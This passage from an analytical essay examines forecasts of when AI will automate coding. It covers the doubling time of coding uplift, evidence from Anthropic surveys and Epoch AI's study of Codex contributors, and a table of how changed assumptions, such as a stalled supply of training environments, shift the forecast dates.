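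The five-month doubling time comes from a period when companies already had trouble finding experts and checking tasks. Any effect those problems had on the growth of uplift is already included in that figure, so a forecaster who added time for them would count them twice. A later date is justified only if the supply of useful environments will grow more slowly than before, or if progress will depend more on that supply.

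Kokotajlo's estimate also leaves some room for a slowdown. Anthropic employees estimated their coding uplift at 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and at 4x with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The uplift above 1x grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought uplift was growing more slowly. At 3.5 months, the Automated Coder would arrive after 15 months, so his more cautious figure adds six months to the forecast, almost as much as the seven-month delay in the table's twofold case.

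But the survey figures are weak evidence. The first is a median from a survey that selected 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the second is a geometric mean. Because the groups and the averages differ, comparing the figures could distort the doubling time in either direction. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, though this wouldn't affect the doubling time if they exaggerated the excess by the same factor each time.

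Epoch AI found signs of growing uplift at OpenAI without relying on employees' impressions. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models estimate how long each accepted change would take an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of contributor-days produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

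If uplift did grow over that year, any shortage of environments was not severe enough to stop it. But the increase is weak evidence of how fast uplift would have grown with more or better environments, and it doesn't convert directly into a doubling time.

### Comparison with other disputed assumptions

Changing the assumed shape of time-horizon growth has moved the forecasts much further than any published allowance for data. Kokotajlo expected each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last. In December 2025, he tried a constant doubling time and kept his other settings fixed, which moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. A constant doubling time of about 4 months, the faster pace seen since 2024, gave 2030.

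A commenter writing to titotal, a blogger who had criticized AI 2027's timelines model, got an even later date, 2042, by making time horizons grow exponentially with effective compute in the December model. The commenter's other settings probably differed from Kokotajlo's.

The table compares this dispute with other changes. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Model put the superhuman coder five years later than AI 2027's time horizon model did. The three rows about that milestone come from AI Futures Project's explanation of the difference, and updated parameter estimates account for the remaining year. The rows about the uplift model use the formula above again, changing one assumption at a time.

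| Changed assumption | Forecast | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons grow at a constant rate | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's December settings | 5 years later |
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | Superhuman coder | about 2 years later |
| Compute and the research workforce grow more slowly | Superhuman coder | about 1 year later |
| Experiment compute limits progress | Superhuman coder | about 1 year later |
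| Today's uplift is 1.2x | Uplift model | 12 months later |
| Today's uplift is 4x | Uplift model | 8 months earlier |
| The Automated Coder requires 32x uplift | Uplift model | 4 months later |
| Environment supply grows twofold a year | Uplift model | 7 months later |
| Environment supply stops growing | Uplift model | 21 months later |

In the December forecast, changing the shape of time-horizon growth lengthened the wait for the Automated Coder from roughly four years to about nine. Stopping the growth of environments in the uplift model lengthens the wait from 21 months to 42. The effects in years are not entirely comparable, because the Automated Coder was further away in the December forecast, but they are fairly similar as a proportion of the original wait. However, the halt is an extreme case, while constant growth in time horizons is a common assumption.

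The dispute about the curve's shape matters much less in the uplift model, where only 4.25 doublings remain. The Automated Coder would arrive after about 18 months if each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, and after about 25 months if each took 10 percent longer. In Lifland's version of AI 2027's time horizon method, which needed 16 doublings, the same two assumptions gave results more than ten years apart. Forecasters who rely on uplift can therefore worry less about the curve's shape, but they need better estimates of today's uplift and its growth rate. A change in environment supply would affect the growth rate.

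Experiment compute was also once a missing input, and it may be the most useful precedent for adding environments to a model. Environments for ordinary coding would probably move the date by less than the year in the table, because AI coders can build many of them but cannot produce more chips just by writing code. Environments for projects that only experts can grade could be as hard to increase as the supply of chips. If automating a company's coding depended on them, a delay of a year or more would be plausible.
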